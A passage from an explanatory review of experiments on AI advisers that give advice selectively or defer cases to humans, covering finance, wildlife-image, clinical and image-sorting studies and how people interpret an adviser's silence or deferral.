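The timing of the burden questions is also a problem, because an expert who had come to distrust the adviser might both reject its advice and report that it was hard to know when to rely on it. The researchers randomised which adviser people had, but they could not randomise how burdened they felt. They describe the result as consistent with their explanation, not as proof of it.

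### Too much advice, or pointless advice?

Wolczynski and colleagues also checked when the difference among self-rated experts appeared. They compared acceptance before and after each person first met either a silence or one of the constant adviser's special recommendations to switch. This comparison covers only questions on which the person's first choice was a bad one:

| Adviser | Accepted before | Accepted after |
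|---|---|---|
| Constant | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Selective | 60.6% | 67.2% |

The two groups started at similar levels of acceptance, so the instructions alone probably did not cause the later difference. The researchers conclude that silence kept acceptance from falling but did not raise it above where it started. Such a decline would fit the behaviour of the radiologists who stopped weighing their tools' results.

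However, the comparison uses only 182 answers. The difference between the groups afterwards is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013), but the fall with the constant adviser is less certain (p = 0.082). The published standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.13 for the difference between the two groups' changes.

The decline may also have come from the kind of advice rather than the amount. On two questions, the constant adviser recommended a different option whatever the person had chosen. About three-quarters of first choices were already good, so switching usually gained nothing. Ordinary advice would have contradicted people an average of about 0.5 times across those two questions, rather than twice. The experiment therefore compares silence with mostly pointless contradictions, and experts who knew their choices were sound had some reason to lose patience.

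The researchers defend this design by arguing that a good selective adviser would suppress these recommendations. They also checked whether experts accepted less advice later if the constant adviser had contradicted them more often, and found no sign of it. But everyone with that adviser got the two special recommendations, so the number of contradictions varied only with the mistakes people made on the other four questions. The check therefore cannot measure the effect of the special recommendations. A third group that received ordinary advice on every question would have helped to separate the two explanations.

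### Did decisions improve?

These are the shares of final answers that were right:

| Participants | Questions | Constant adviser | Selective adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 3–6 | 85% | 82% |
| Self-rated experts | 7–8 | 78% | 87% |
| Everyone else | 3–6 | 93% | 84% |
| Everyone else | 7–8 | 90% | 85% |

In an exploratory analysis of the last two questions, the selective adviser improved the final accuracy of self-rated experts relative to everyone else (p = 0.036). The analysis adjusts for whether the first choice was right. The adjustment matters because the experts with the selective adviser were already ahead by 71% to 65% before they saw any advice, which accounts for about six of the nine points in the table.

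On questions 3 to 6, some people never received a correction they needed because the adviser stayed silent. The silence was random, so a system that withheld only useless advice would do less harm. But the advice in this experiment was always correct, so accepting it could never make a decision worse. If an adviser is sometimes wrong, an expert who becomes more receptive will accept more of its mistakes too.

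Wolczynski and colleagues recommend selective advice for confident, experienced users and constant advice for people who depend on guidance. A system could also let users request a withheld prediction. This might suit both groups, since Giacchetta and colleagues found that people followed advice less when they had not asked for it. Neither suggestion is supported yet by evidence from professionals at work, because this experiment lasted about 15 minutes and used online participants.

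### What silence can mean

A radiologist who receives no prediction still learns something if she knows when the system stays silent. Suppose she is right on 80% of scans, and consider three systems that all show the same message, "No advice available":

| When the system is silent | How often she is right when it is silent |
|---|---|
| At random | 80% |
| On 90% of the scans she gets right and 50% of those she gets wrong | 88% |
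| On 80% of hard scans and 20% of easy ones | 74% |

The last row assumes that half of the scans are hard, and that the radiologist is right on 70% of these and 90% of the easy ones. Silence from the second system is a sign that her answer is probably right, so she can reasonably move on, but silence from the third is a sign that the scan is difficult and she should look again. If she mistakes the third system for the second, she will relax on the scans where she is most likely to be wrong. Similarly, the "don't know" answer in McLaughlin and Spiess's model is useful because the radiologist knows which cases lead to it.

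In the finance experiment, participants had read that the adviser spoke only when its advice would be highly valuable, so they could reasonably have taken its silence as approval of their choice. The silence was actually random, and about a quarter of first choices were wrong on the questions where the adviser stayed silent. The researchers did not ask participants how they interpreted the silence, and without feedback, participants could not discover that it was random.

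### Telling people that a model has deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested what to tell people when a model defers a case to them. Each of the 198 participants judged whether an animal was present in each of 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Participants did not know that the model had deferred all of these images. For each image, they saw no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

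People were right 58.4% of the time with no message, and 61.9% of the time when they learned only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think that people took the deferral as a sign that the image was hard and concentrated more. They did not analyse how long people spent on each image, which would have helped to test this.

Showing the prediction reduced people's accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over images with and without the note about deferral. The researchers had chosen the images so that the model was right on half of them. Without any message, people agreed with the model on about 70% of the images it got right, but only 45% of those it got wrong. Wrong predictions therefore contradicted people more often than right ones did, so showing predictions had more chances to mislead people than to correct them. This supports plain deferral, at least for a model that defers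 when it is unsure.

Bondi and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other tasks, and a later test with clinicians supports this warning. Jabbour and colleagues had 259 clinicians each treat three patients without AI, then six more with a model that scored possible causes of respiratory failure. One group saw every score, while the other saw the "defers to you" message in place of scores that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. About 89% of the hidden scores were wrong.

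These are the results for the conditions on which the model's score was potentially harmful:

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The potentially harmful score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the scores brought unneeded treatments back to about their original level, but clinicians still missed needed treatments more often than they had without AI. For a patient with pneumonia, a missed treatment may be worse than an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

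Clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Before starting, they had to confirm that a deferral did not mean this, but they may have forgotten it while treating a patient. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that showing scores for the other causes drew attention to them and away from the cause whose score was hidden. This could not happen in the Serengeti experiment, where participants had only one question to answer about each image.

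The clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, as the participants in the Serengeti experiment may have done, but they still missed more treatments. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience may teach people what a deferral means, though the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians. The clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could also explain part of the change.

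### When the system chooses a person's work

A deferral does not always mean that a case is hard for people. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, used a model that estimated both its own chance of being right and a person's, and passed on the images where the person's was higher. In their experiment, 196 people each sorted 20 distorted images into 16 categories:

| Images | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1–5) | Confidence in own ability (1–7) |
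|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |
| Delegated, and people knew | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Delegated, but people did not know | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |

The model would have been right on only 60% of the delegated images. When people answered these and the model answered the rest, accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. This is evidence from real people that deferral can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues also found, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, that joint performance improved when an AI delegated to people, but not when people delegated to the AI.

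Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to people's greater confidence in their own ability. A simpler explanation is that the model gave people images that are easy for humans, which made them both more accurate and more confident. Participants reported their confidence only after finishing the task, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The higher satisfaction is still useful to know about, whatever its cause, because a deferral system could have left people with only frustrating cases.

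Knowing about the delegation made little difference, which seems to conflict with the Serengeti result. But with roughly 65 people in each group, this experiment could easily have missed a gain of three or four percentage points. The two experiments also differed in which images were left to people. The Serengeti model deferred on images for which its predictions were uncertain, and people found these hard too, so being told about a deferral gave them a reason to take more care. In the later experiment, the delegated images were mostly easy for people.

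A deferral rule can affect people who know nothing about it, through the mix of cases they receive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that common deferral methods pass on a disproportionate share of rare cases. In a set of chest X-rays where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training scans, three methods deferred a tenth of all scans but between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class. A radiologist who knew this would have reason to suspect disease more often in the scans she received.

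Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some received a balanced set, and others a set dominated by one type. Those with a lopsided set made more mistakes on the common type, whichever type it was. The researchers suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers after giving the same one many times, as students do when a multiple-choice test has a long run of "B" answers. The deferral loss cannot capture this effect because it treats each case separately.
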